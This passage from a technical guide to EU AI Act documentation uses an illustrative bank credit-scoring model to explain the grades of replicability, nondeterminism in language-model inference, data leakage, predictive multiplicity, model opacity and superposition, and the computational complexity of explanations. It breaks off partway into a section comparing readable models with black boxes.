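- Same model: someone who runs the training code again on the same data ends up with the same model.
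- Same finding: another team, working from the written description with its own code, also finds that the method catches about 70% of defaulters.
- New data: the figure holds for applicants who were not in the original test.

A provider may be able to promise one of these and not another. "Replicability" is a convenient umbrella word for all four, because the narrower terms have no settled meaning. The US National Academies call a result reproducible if the same data and code give it again, and replicable if a new study with its own data agrees. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists, used the two words roughly the other way round until 2020. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, set a stricter standard than either, requiring that the code and data be available and that the analysis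 be correct. Without the requirement of correctness, a result caused by a bug would count as reproducible, because rerunning the code repeats the bug. An author should therefore state in the technical file which of the four the provider tested, instead of writing "our results are reproducible".

### What the Act requires

Articles 11 to 15 and Annex IV of the EU AI Act don't explicitly require replicability. The closest items in the European Commission's text of the annex are the software versions, hardware, computing resources, test logs and record of changes. The annex doesn't mention random seeds or copies of the training code or data. An author could fill in every item and still leave an outsider unable to train the same model.

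Article 15's requirement of consistent performance also comes close to a replicability requirement. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that the Act neither defines "consistently" nor explains how to measure it. They suggest it could mean low variance in a metric over time, but add that random starting values make some variation unavoidable, so somebody still has to decide how much is acceptable.

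The automatic logs come closest to the first grade. In its draft logging standard, CEN-CENELEC interprets traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail to verify that it was running as the version placed on the market and within its purpose. Reconstructing what happened falls short of being able to reproduce it. The ten-year retention duty covers only the file, not the training data.

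### Why the same inputs can give different outputs

Training usually involves chance. The bank's software builds each of its 600 trees on a random part of the training loans, and a neural network starts from random parameters. The computer gets its random numbers from a formula that begins with a number called the seed, so the same seed gives the same sequence. If nobody sets the seed, the software may pick a new one each time, and the model comes out slightly different.

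Fixing the random seed doesn't make a result replicable if the data arrive in a different order. A database query that doesn't specify a sort order may return the same 120,000 loans in a different order next week. The same seed would still select row 17, but that row would now hold a different borrower's loan. Sorting by loan number fixes this.

Rounding is a subtler cause of differing results. Computers store most fractions with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of an addition can change its result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The effect grows with fewer digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives a three-digit example in which 1,230 + 23.4 comes out as 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. The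 company also added the same eight numbers in thousands of random orders and got 102 different totals.

A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models, splits a long sum among many cores. If the program adds each core's result as it arrives, the order of addition depends on which cores finish first, which can vary from run to run. Many programs avoid this, but some training steps do not.

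A difference in the sixteenth digit is usually harmless. But at each branch of a tree, the bank's training software picks the question that best separates defaulters from repayers. If two questions are almost tied, the last digit can determine which one it picks. Each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it, so one changed branch can alter all the later trees.

Scorer 3.2 involves no randomness once training is over. It is a fixed sum over fixed trees, so the same 40 inputs give the same score on the same software and hardware. The bank should therefore reach the first grade of replicability with little effort. If a logged application scores differently on a second run, the likely cause is a fault, such as the software fetching the applicant's current debts instead of those on the day she applied.

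### Language models at temperature zero

Even the first grade of replicability is harder to reach with systems built on large language models. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the program always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same question always produces the same text.

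Thinking Machines Lab tested this by giving Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 texts gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the texts differed more after that.

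Thinking Machines Lab found that a model's answers to the same prompt varied because the batch size varied. A server processes many users' requests together, and it splits its sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. A different split changes the order of addition and the rounding, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. One user's answer therefore depended on how busy the server was. Many engineers instead blame cores that finish in an unpredictable order, but the lab found that the operations that generate text give identical results when the whole workload is identical.

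The company rewrote the three operations responsible to add numbers in the same order at any batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The fix made the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing language models, reports a throughput loss of roughly 33% for such settings and notes that hosted interfaces currently offer no guarantee of identical outputs. A provider that runs its own model can reach the first grade by accepting the slowdown, but one that rents a model through a supplier's interface generally can't.

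Different hardware has a similar effect. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) changed only the number and type of GPUs and the batch size, again with no deliberate randomness, and one reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9%. A provider that tests a model on one machine and sells it for use on another therefore has reason to fill in the annex's hardware items precisely.

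Small differences matter more when a system takes many steps, because each step builds on the last. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out a task. They ran twelve set-ups ten times each on the same 500 programming problems. Within each set-up, the share of problems solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst runs. One agent's scores still varied at temperature zero, from 18.2% to 21.4%, and averaged 20.4%, about a third lower than the 31.4% it averaged at its recommended setting.

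An improvement of two or three points on a single run may therefore be luck. The confidence intervals in the accuracy section account only for the choice of test cases, not for variation between runs on the same cases. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend running each task several times independently and calculating beforehand how many runs are needed to detect the improvement the developer expects.

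Identical wording is not always worth the effort, though. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), the model Opus 4.6 wrote 6 to 11 different versions of the same program at temperature zero, and every version was correct. They differed in things like variable names and comments. The provider of a system that writes text would do better to test whether the decision or the facts change between runs than whether every character matches.

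### Data leakage

A result can be reproduced exactly and still be wrong. The most common reason in machine learning is data leakage, in which the model gets information in training or testing that it would not have in real use. The test score is then too high every time anyone runs the code.

Suppose two of the bank's past borrowers worked for the same bakery. One repaid, and her loan is in the training set. The other defaulted, and his loan is in the test set. A model can't use an employer's name directly, so a preparation script replaces it with the default rate among that employer's staff. If the script runs on the training set alone, the bakery's rate is 0%. If it runs on all the data before the split, the rate is 50%, because it includes the default that the model will be tested on. Across thousands of small employers, the model learns that a high employer rate goes with default, and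 the rates in the test set partly reveal the outcomes it is supposed to predict. A new applicant's rate can't reveal the outcome this way, because the loan doesn't have one yet.

Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, measured this effect using invented categories unrelated to the outcome. With about five cases per category, the mistake raised the AUROC by an average of 2.4 points across eight data sets. In a further test with one type of model, the gain was 5.9 points with two cases per category and 0.6 with fifty.

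Leakage can also come from an input that doesn't exist yet when the model makes its prediction. If the bank's 40 facts included the number of reminder letters sent, the model would look excellent, because the bank sends reminders to people who have already stopped paying. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a real case in which a model predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient took drugs for it.

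Their 2023 survey collected 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields, which together had found leakage in 294 papers. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. The list includes only known failures, so it can't be used to estimate a rate for science as a whole, but the share of affected papers in a single review can be high. One review, on predicting court decisions, found pitfalls in 156 of 171 papers. A 2025 review of brain-scan studies, which *scicode-lint* (2026) cites, found procedures consistent with leakage in 45% of them.

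Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined papers on predicting civil wars, in which complex models had appeared to far outperform logistic regression, a simple, decades-old statistical method. All the papers that claimed this contained leakage, and once it was corrected, the complex models were not substantively better. This matters for the bank, which chose 600 trees over a twelve-line scorecard because they ranked five more pairs in a hundred correctly. In Sharma's experiments, copying a fifth of the test cases into the training data raised the AUROC of random forests, which also combine many trees, by 2.6 points and that of logistic regression by only 0.7. Duplicates alone could therefore produce a good part of a lead like that of the bank's model. Leakage can also favour the simpler model. When Sharma let the software choose its inputs using all the outcomes, logistic regression gained about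 2.5 points and the forests 0.7.

Some kinds of leakage barely affect results. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compared procedures with and without leakage on 2,047 data sets. Rescaling the inputs on all the data before the split, a standard textbook example of leakage, changed the AUROC by no more than 0.005. Training with ten seeds and reporting the best one raised it by 0.045 on average, and choosing between models by their test results raised it by 0.040. The gain from picking seeds disappeared at around 5,000 cases, so it is a danger mainly for providers with little data and for small groups within a large test. The record has to show how many seeds the provider tried, because a lucky result can be reproduced from its seed as easily as any other.

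Lenders can also overstate a model's accuracy by ignoring when loans were made. If the bank drew its test set at random from all years, the model would train on loans from 2023 and then be tested on loans from 2019. Roth found that random splitting added 0.023 to the AUROC on data sets that change over time. The bank avoided this by training on loans up to 2023 and testing on those from 2024.

Reading the civil-war papers would not have revealed any of their errors. To rule out leakage, an inspector will need the code and probably the data.

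### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even if the bank's data is clean and its seeds are fixed, it could reasonably have used another seed or left out the loans from 2018. The resulting model might have performed just as well overall but led the bank to refuse different people. Researchers call this model multiplicity, or predictive multiplicity when they mean the conflicting predictions.

Simple arithmetic shows how far it could go. Two models disagree about an applicant exactly when one of them is right and the other wrong, so

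share of disagreements = e₁ + e₂ − 2b

where e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and b is the share of applicants whom both get wrong. The bank's scorer is wrong about 11% of applicants. A second model with the same error rate could make the very same mistakes and never disagree with the first. If the two had no mistakes in common, they would disagree about 22% of applicants, or 2,200 people in 10,000.

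Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose a measure for each person, the conflict ratio. The provider trains many models of similar accuracy and counts how many give each answer:

conflict ratio = votes for the less common answer / number of models

The ratio is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. The researchers calculated it for people in COMPAS, a set of US records used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. With 500 models of comparable accuracy, about 48% of people had a ratio above zero. An exhaustive search that produced over two million models raised the share to 52%.

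Those figures sound worse than they are, because the 48% includes everyone for whom even one of the 500 models gave a different answer. The models were almost evenly split on far fewer people. The result also depends on how close in accuracy models must be to count as comparable. In their other main experiments, Frohnapfel and colleagues admitted models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best one, and few banks would call such a model equally good. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found that similarly accurate models of prisoners' risk agreed far more often than the theoretical worst case would suggest. Multiplicity is probably severe for some data sets and mild for others, and a provider won't know which applies until it has measured its own.

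The measurement is manageable for a model like the bank's if the bank varies the data as well as the seed. Frohnapfel and colleagues ran an artificial test in which half the cases were true toss-ups. They badly underestimated the conflict when they trained 10,000 models on the same data, but came much closer with only 200 models, each trained on a random redraw of the data.

Suppose the bank trains 100 versions in this way, all with nearly the same recall and error costs, and 46 of them flag a certain applicant. The bank happens to use one of the 46, so it refuses her. She might well have defaulted, so the refusal may be correct. But the bank can't honestly tell her that its data supported refusal, because more than half of its equally good models didn't flag her. Another applicant, whom 98 versions flag, has much less reason to call his refusal arbitrary.

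Frohnapfel and colleagues want providers to give deployers a tool that calculates the ratio for every applicant, so that a person can look closely at the disputed cases. They base this on Annex IV's requirement for accuracy figures for specific persons, but accept that deployers currently have no duty to use such a tool. Their legal reading is debatable because the ratio measures agreement, not accuracy. All 100 versions could be wrong about the same applicant, especially one who resembles the people the bank has always refused. The ratio is still useful for alerting the loan officer to disputed cases.

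Another remedy, used by Singh and Castillo, is to give each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the models assigns, which removes the bad luck of being assessed by a harsher model. A bank that did this would lend to more people, including more who would default, so it would have to redo its cost calculation. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes using new data to correct models where they disagree until they converge. However, models can make the same predictions for different reasons. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit-scoring models with identical predictions, one influenced by gender and the other based on factors such as income and tax history.

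### What to record

Records often turn out to be incomplete when someone tries to use them. A 2018 study cited in *scicode-lint* put the computational reproducibility of articles in the journal *Science* at 26%. The table lists what the provider of a scoring model would need to keep for each grade, along with a check the provider can run before an inspector does. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes.

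| Grade | What to keep | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Same output | Model file and its fingerprint; software versions; hardware; cut-off; exact inputs of each case | Score 1,000 logged applications again |
| Same model | Training code; sorted copy of the data; seeds; all settings; number of parallel processes | Train again from the archive and compare the decisions |
| Same finding | Definition of default; exclusions; preparation steps in order; rule for splitting the data; formulas for metrics; every run, including discarded ones | Have a colleague rebuild the test from the description alone |
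| New data | Dates, population and default rate of each test; the acceptable change, set in advance | Repeat the test on the newest loans with known outcomes |

Two common tools automate much of this work. A container packages a program with the exact versions of the software it needs, and an experiment tracker records the settings and results of every training run. *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, an engineering guide to Article 15, links containers to consistent performance and tracking to the duty to declare accuracy metrics. A tracker also makes it harder to leave out the random seeds that gave worse results. For leakage, Kapoor and Narayanan offer a "model info sheet", a 21-question form on which developers must argue that each type of leakage is absent.

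The provider also has to say how close is close enough. The bank's entry, with illustrative figures, could be: *We trained Scorer 3.2 five times from the archived code and data with the recorded seed, and all five models gave identical scores. We had fixed the seed before the first run. With 100 redrawn training sets, AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.82. For 4% of applicants, the conflict ratio was above 0.3, and a second loan officer reviews any refusal among them.*

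### Where the record runs out

Some results become impossible to repeat, however careful the provider is. If the bank used a supplier's language model to read payslips and the supplier withdrew that version, nobody could run it again, even with the settings in the bank's log. The bank can keep every input and output, ask in its contract for notice before the supplier withdraws a version, and run a fixed set of test payslips through the old and new versions while both are available. These steps preserve evidence of what the old version did, but nobody can find out later how it would have handled an input it was never given.

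Personal data pose a harder problem because some rules require deletion while others require retention. EU data protection law generally forbids keeping personal data for longer than their purpose requires, and customers can sometimes have their records erased. CEN-CENELEC's draft requires providers to keep logs until a harm can be identified and attributed, if that harm could be irreversible. Once the bank deletes its training loans, nobody can train the same model again or search the data for leakage. Erasing even one customer's records changes the data set's fingerprint. It is sensible to run the retraining and leakage checks while the data still exist and have someone independent sign the report. The bank can then keep the model, the code, the datasheet and the fingerprint, but an inspector in 2035 would have to trust the signed report for the results of those checks.

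The last limit on replication is cost. A model of 600 small trees trains quickly on an ordinary computer, so the bank has no good reason not to repeat the training, even a hundred times. Training a large language model can cost many millions of euros, and no authority will repeat it to check a file. The provider of a system built on such a model can realistically offer a fixed version, repeated test runs with the spread of their results, and regular tests on new data.

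## Why many models resist explanation

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) describes three sources of opacity. A model's owner may keep it secret, an outsider may be unable to read code or statistics, or the way the model itself works may make it hard to understand. An owner can end secrecy by disclosing the model, and an authority that lacks expertise can hire a statistician. Neither step would help the bank's modelling team, which already has the code, the data and the expertise but still can't say in a few sentences why Scorer 3.2 ranks one applicant above another.

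People use "black box" both for a secret model and for one that nobody can follow. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC (2025) separate these meanings in a technical specification on explainability. They call a system a closed box if a program can obtain only its outputs, and an opaque box if the system doesn't hold its criteria and decision process in an intelligible form. They note that access alone doesn't make a system intelligible, because people usually can't make sense of millions of parameters even when they can see every one.

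A model can be hard to explain because its owner keeps it secret, or because people can't follow it even when it is fully disclosed. A lender that uses a supplier's credit-scoring model through an interface can't inspect the model. If the supplier disclosed every parameter, the lender might still not understand the scores any better. By contrast, anyone could follow a secret twelve-line scorecard once its owner published it. The rest of this section covers models that remain opaque after disclosure.

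### Many small rules and the ways they combine

Training doesn't reward rules for being easy to understand, so it will favour a complicated rule over a simple one if the complicated rule predicts slightly better. Developers often add a penalty for large parameters, which pushes the model towards simpler arithmetic, but arithmetic that is simple for a computer need not resemble anything a person would do.

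In the bank's scorer, each of the 600 trees applies three yes-or-no tests in a row, which lead to one of eight end points, each with a number attached (all figures are illustrative). To score an applicant, the software applies 1,800 tests and adds up 600 numbers. Each step is easy enough for a clerk to do on paper, but the clerk would get the right score with hardly any idea of why it was high. ISO/IEC use the word "simulatability" for people's ability to apply a model's criteria mentally and arrive at its output. The scorecard has this property, or comes close to it, but the trees do not.

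The trees are hard to summarise because their inputs interact. On the scorecard, a missed payment always adds the same number of points, so one line describes its whole effect. In a tree, the effect of one answer depends on the other answers, so no single figure describes it. A missed payment might raise the estimated risk by one percentage point for an applicant with few debts, by six for an applicant with many, and by only two if the applicant with many debts has held the same job for twenty years.

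The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of inputs. With n inputs there are

n(n − 1) / 2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2) / 6 triples.

The bank's 40 inputs form 780 pairs and 9,880 triples. A model with 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Most of these combinations probably have little effect, but nobody knows beforehand which ones matter. An analyst who spent one minute on each of the bank's triples would need about four working weeks, and would have to repeat the work every January, when the bank retrains the model.

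### Units with several meanings

An analyst can at least tell what each question in the trees is about, because it names an input such as income or debt. A neural network, the kind of model behind all large language models, has no such questions. It consists of layers of small calculators called units or neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its parameters, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

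In some image models, a fair number of units each stand for one recognisable thing, which makes those units easier to explain. Such units are rare in language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a unit that responds to city names, date formats, programming terms and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call a unit like this polysemantic. They use "feature" for a property the network represents, such as "this word is a city name", whether or not any one unit corresponds to it.

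One cause of polysemantic units is fairly harmless. A network that represents two features with two units could give each feature its own unit, or it could spread both features over both units, like rotating the axes of a graph by 45 degrees. Each unit then responds to both features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, points out that this rotation loses no information. An analyst who knew the angle could rotate the axes back and read the features separately.

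Superposition is harder to undo. It occurs when a network represents more features than it has units, so that the features must overlap. Shi and colleagues work through a case with three features and two units. Imagine a small network in which two units must carry three rare facts about an applicant: a past bankruptcy (A), seasonal work (B) and a guarantee for somebody else's loan (C). Each fact gets a direction in the plane, at 120 degrees to the other two:

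A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first number in each pair is what the fact adds to the first unit, and the second is what it adds to the second unit. The first unit therefore responds to all three facts, and B and C each involve both units. An analyst who looked at one unit at a time would find no clear meaning in either.

To read a fact back, the network multiplies the two unit values by that fact's direction and adds the products. If only A is present, the reading for A is 1, and the readings for B and C are −0.5 each, which is interference. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, and the result is exactly right. The trick works less well when several facts are present together:

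| Facts present | Readings for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If two of the facts apply, the readings are at half strength. If all three apply, the directions cancel out, and no method of reading could distinguish this applicant from one to whom none applies.

An even smaller example shows why training would produce such an arrangement. Suppose two features share one unit, with one adding 1 to it and the other subtracting 1, and each is present independently with probability p. The network makes a mistake only when both are present, which happens with probability p², and then it misses both, so it averages 2p² errors per case. If the network gave the unit to one feature and ignored the other, it would average p errors per case. At p = 5%, sharing the unit produces 0.005 errors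 per case and ignoring a feature produces 0.05, ten times as many. Sharing produces fewer errors whenever p is below one half, and most things a text might mention are far rarer than that.

Trained networks do learn these arrangements. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the work that established this account. When all the features were usually present, the networks stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and the geometry may well be tidier in toy models than in large ones. But the pressure to share units should be greater in a large language model,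 because it deals with an enormous number of rare features. It also has more room to share, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Superposition can mislead auditors. To find out whether a network has inferred an applicant's sex from other facts, an auditor may train a probe, a simple model that predicts the property from the network's unit values. Suppose the property shares a unit with another feature, as in the one-unit example, and each is present in 5% of cases. By Shi and colleagues' formulas, a probe with a ReLU would account for about 95% of the variation in the property, but a linear probe could never account for more than 50%. If a provider reports in the technical file that a linear probe found little trace of sex or ethnic origin, an inspector should ask whether anyone tried a more flexible probe.

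### A method that no person would use

An analyst who separates the features may still not recognise them. Elhage and colleagues speculate that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, might rely on some chemical structure that scientists don't initially understand. Researchers have since taken apart a small network and found that it uses features no person would choose for the task.

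In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For 100 and 20, the sum is 120, so the answer is 7. A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if necessary. The network saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs in training and eventually answered nearly all the others correctly. It had a little over 200,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

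Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns numbers into angles. In one of its calculations, each step of 1 is a turn of 14/113 of a full circle. After 113 steps the angle has gone round exactly 14 times and is back at the start, so 120 lands at the same angle as 7 without any subtraction. The network combines the angles of its two inputs using identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

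It then scores each possible answer c using the cosine of the angle between a + b and c. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

One such calculation isn't enough. With steps of 14/113, the wrong answer 15 gets a cosine of 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer 7. The network therefore repeats the calculation with steps of 35/113, where 15 gets −0.99, and with three more step sizes. In simplified form, its score for an answer c is

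cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113), added up over k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Only the correct answer gets the maximum from all five key frequencies. The evidence that the network works this way is strong, because the researchers intervened in it. Performance fell to chance when they removed the five key frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed the other 95% of frequencies.

So an opaque network can have an exact and fairly short explanation. But finding it took specialists, even though the network does only one sum, and their explanation was incomplete. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), published almost two years later, the 2023 account did not explain how the network's main block of units carries out its part of the calculation, and researchers were still treating that block as a black box. An analyst also can't assume that the explanation holds for the next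 network. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes research in which networks trained on this kind of sum learned one of two methods. Researchers call one "Clock", because it resembles the way people read a clock, and the other "Pizza". Both give the right answers, so accuracy tests would not reveal which one a network had learned. A bank that retrained a neural network every January would have to recheck any explanation of how it works each time.

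### How hard it is to compute a reason

A loan officer with a queue of customers might want only the few facts that settled one case, and doesn't need the whole decision process. Computer scientists call a set of inputs a sufficient reason if those inputs fix the decision whatever values the other inputs take. If a model uses 40 facts, all 40 together are always a sufficient reason but a useless one, so the interesting question is how to find the smallest.

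Finding a smallest sufficient reason is easy for a linear model, which adds up points. Suppose a scorecard flags anyone with 5 points or more, and gives 4 for missed payments, 3 for high debts, 1 for a new job and 1 for having no savings. An applicant with all four has 9 points. The software takes the facts in order, from most points to fewest, until the ones it has taken total at least 5 without the others. Missed payments give 4 and adding high debts makes 7, so those two facts are a smallest sufficient reason.

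Sorting fails when inputs interact, because no input has a fixed number of points. The software may then have to search among the sets of inputs, and 40 inputs form about 1.1 trillion sets. To check one set, it must confirm that no combination of values for the remaining inputs would change the decision. For a neural network, each of these checks is itself a hard search.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proved that the difficulty depends on the type of model. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, extended the analysis to ensembles, which combine the votes of many smaller models, as the bank's scorer does. The table also covers a second question: what is the smallest number of inputs that would have to change to reverse the decision?

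| Model | Smallest sufficient reason | Smallest change that reverses the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| One decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Many decision trees | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |

"Polynomial time" means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which a computer can usually manage. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method that solves every case of an NP-complete problem, although a computer can quickly check a proposed answer. Computer scientists believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still, because even checking an answer may take more than polynomial time. On both questions, the bank's 600 trees are in the same complexity class as a neural network.

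Bassan, Amir and colleagues also found that making each tree smaller doesn't remove the difficulty, but using only a few trees makes several kinds of explanation feasible. Finding the smallest sufficient reason remains hard, because it is hard even for a single tree. A bank that wants an ensemble that is easier to explain should therefore reduce the number of trees before reducing their size. But combining even two linear models makes these questions hard, although each is easy to explain alone.

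Explaining a whole model can be computationally easier than explaining a single decision. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) relaxes the definition of an explanation so that the chosen inputs need to fix the decision only with a certain probability. If the developer averages that probability over a fixed data set, a computer can efficiently find a set from which no input can be dropped, even for a neural network. The equivalent task for a single decision is NP-hard. The bank could establish that 14 of its 40 inputs settle the recommendation with 95% probability on average across its test loans (illustrative figures). Applicants are the people most likely to ask for an explanation, but the bank has no such assurance for any individual applicant.

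These results are about the worst cases of each type of model. The bank's scorer may be much easier to explain than the worst ensemble, and a good program might find the smallest reason for most applicants in seconds, so a provider shouldn't cite Σ₂ᵖ-completeness in the file as a reason not to try.

Barceló and colleagues note that their results don't measure human understanding either. People can follow a small decision tree at a glance, yet finding a decision tree's smallest sufficient reasons is NP-complete in general. Which models are easier to explain also depends on the question. If an analyst fixes some facts and asks how many of the possible applicants with those facts the model would flag, the count is easy to compute for a single decision tree and hard for a linear model.

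### Immature tools, or accounts too long to hold

Researchers disagree about how much of this opacity will last. Some think that if networks contain features people could understand, better instruments should eventually find them, as microscopes revealed the structure of cells. Elhage and colleagues hoped in 2022 that a network could be broken down into features that can be understood independently, which would let people reason about the network without holding all of it in their heads. Others hold that a faithful account of some models must be too long for anyone to take in, however good the instruments.

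Evidence for the first view comes from tests in which current tools fail even though a simple answer exists. The best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the unit values of the first as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. Its training penalises errors and the use of many features at once. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues with artificial data that came from only two clusters, so a short, correct description existed. Yet a list of 1,000 randomly constructed features scored better on the autoencoder's training objective than the best list of two.

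The penalty on using many features also causes a fault called absorption. In one language model, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to mark words beginning with S but did not activate on the word "short". The tool had a separate feature for "short" that also encoded its first letter, because the penalty is lower for using one feature than for using two. An analyst who labelled the first feature "begins with S" would have been right about most examples but wrong about "short". Automated scores may not reveal such faults. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, even though their features had barely moved from their random starting points.

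Findings like these are a reason not to trust current explanations too much, but also a reason for optimism about future ones. When a tool misses a known answer, the fault is in the tool, and developers can improve it. However, these findings don't establish that large models have short explanations.

The case for a permanent limit on explanation rests on a mathematical argument about length. The Kolmogorov complexity of a model is the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces all its outputs. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any explanation significantly simpler than the model, by this measure, must differ from it on at least one input. If the simpler explanation matched the model on every input, it would be a program that reproduces all the model's outputs and is shorter than the shortest such program, which is impossible.

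*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) reaches a similar result for explanations of single decisions. It proves that four conditions cannot all hold, including that every decision has a completely faithful explanation and that the explanations are short. It also argues that the theorem rules out long explanations that are easy to grasp because they are regular, like the digits 01 repeated a million times, since such a text has a short description. The paper recommends that the field pursue useful explanations that are not completely faithful.

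These theorems are weaker than they sound. An explanation that was wrong about one loan applicant in ten million would "differ on at least one input", but the error would be too rare to matter to a lender. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to the length of the shortest program. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied has over 200,000 parameters, but where its answers are correct, "add the numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113" reproduces them. That rule misdescribes how the network computes its answers. The theorems are about reproducing outputs, but someone who wants to know whether a model reached its answer for a good reason needs a faithful account of its method, which may be longer.

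The bank's trees make the two views easier to compare. They contain no hidden features, and every question and number is open to inspection, so the bank doesn't need better tools to see inside them. The remaining obstacle is their size, but much of it could be redundant, so size alone doesn't prove the pessimists right. Perhaps a page of rules would give the same recommendation for all but a handful of applicants, and the only way to find out is to look for one. If the search fails, the bank still can't prove that no such page exists, because no general method can compute the length of the shortest program.

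For neural networks, the optimists have the better evidence at present, since known defects in the tools account for some of the failures. Neither side has shown how much of a large model a person could eventually understand. A provider should therefore not write that its model "cannot be explained", which claims more than anyone has established. The bank's entry, with illustrative figures, could be: *Scorer 3.2 is an opaque model. We hold all its parameters, but its 600 trees have 4,800 end points, and a person cannot follow how they combine. We searched for a set of rules that fits on one page, and the best one gave the same recommendation as the scorer for 93% of test applicants. We cannot rule out that a better one exists.*

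## Choosing between a readable model and a black box

Annex IV's line about trade-offs applies when the provider decides what type of model to build, before anyone writes an explanation. The bank's twelve-line scorecard is a readable model, meaning its form is simple enough for a person to follow its whole decision process. The bank chose the 600 trees instead because their AUROC was five points higher. That gap may not justify an opaque model, because its size depends on which readable model the bank tries.

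### Three readable versions of the scorer

Here is a six-line scorecard for the bank (all its figures in this section are illustrative):

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the past year | +2 |
| Debts above 40% of yearly income | +1 |
| Less than a year in present job | +1 |
| No savings | +1 |
| Repaid an earlier loan in full | −1 |
| Customer for ten years or more | −1 |

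A total of S points gives a default probability of 1 / (1 + e^(5 − S)), which is 1.8% for 1 point, 4.7% for 2, 12% for 3 and 27% for 4. The bank flags anyone above 5.7%, which means anyone with 3 points or more. An applicant with a missed payment and a new job has 3 points, and the loan officer can see at once that without the missed payment the applicant would have 1 point and pass.

A short decision tree asks questions in turn, beginning with whether the applicant missed a payment in the past year:

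- Yes, and debts are above 40% of income: 25% risk, flag.
- Yes, but debts are lower: 9% risk, flag.
- No, but less than a year in the job: 7% risk, flag.
- No, and longer in the job: 3% risk, do not flag.

Unlike the scorecard, this tree captures an interaction, since debts count only for people who have missed a payment. But it has only four possible outputs, so the bank can't rank the thousands of applicants who get the same output.

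The third type, the generalised additive model, replaces points with curves:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₀(x₄₀)

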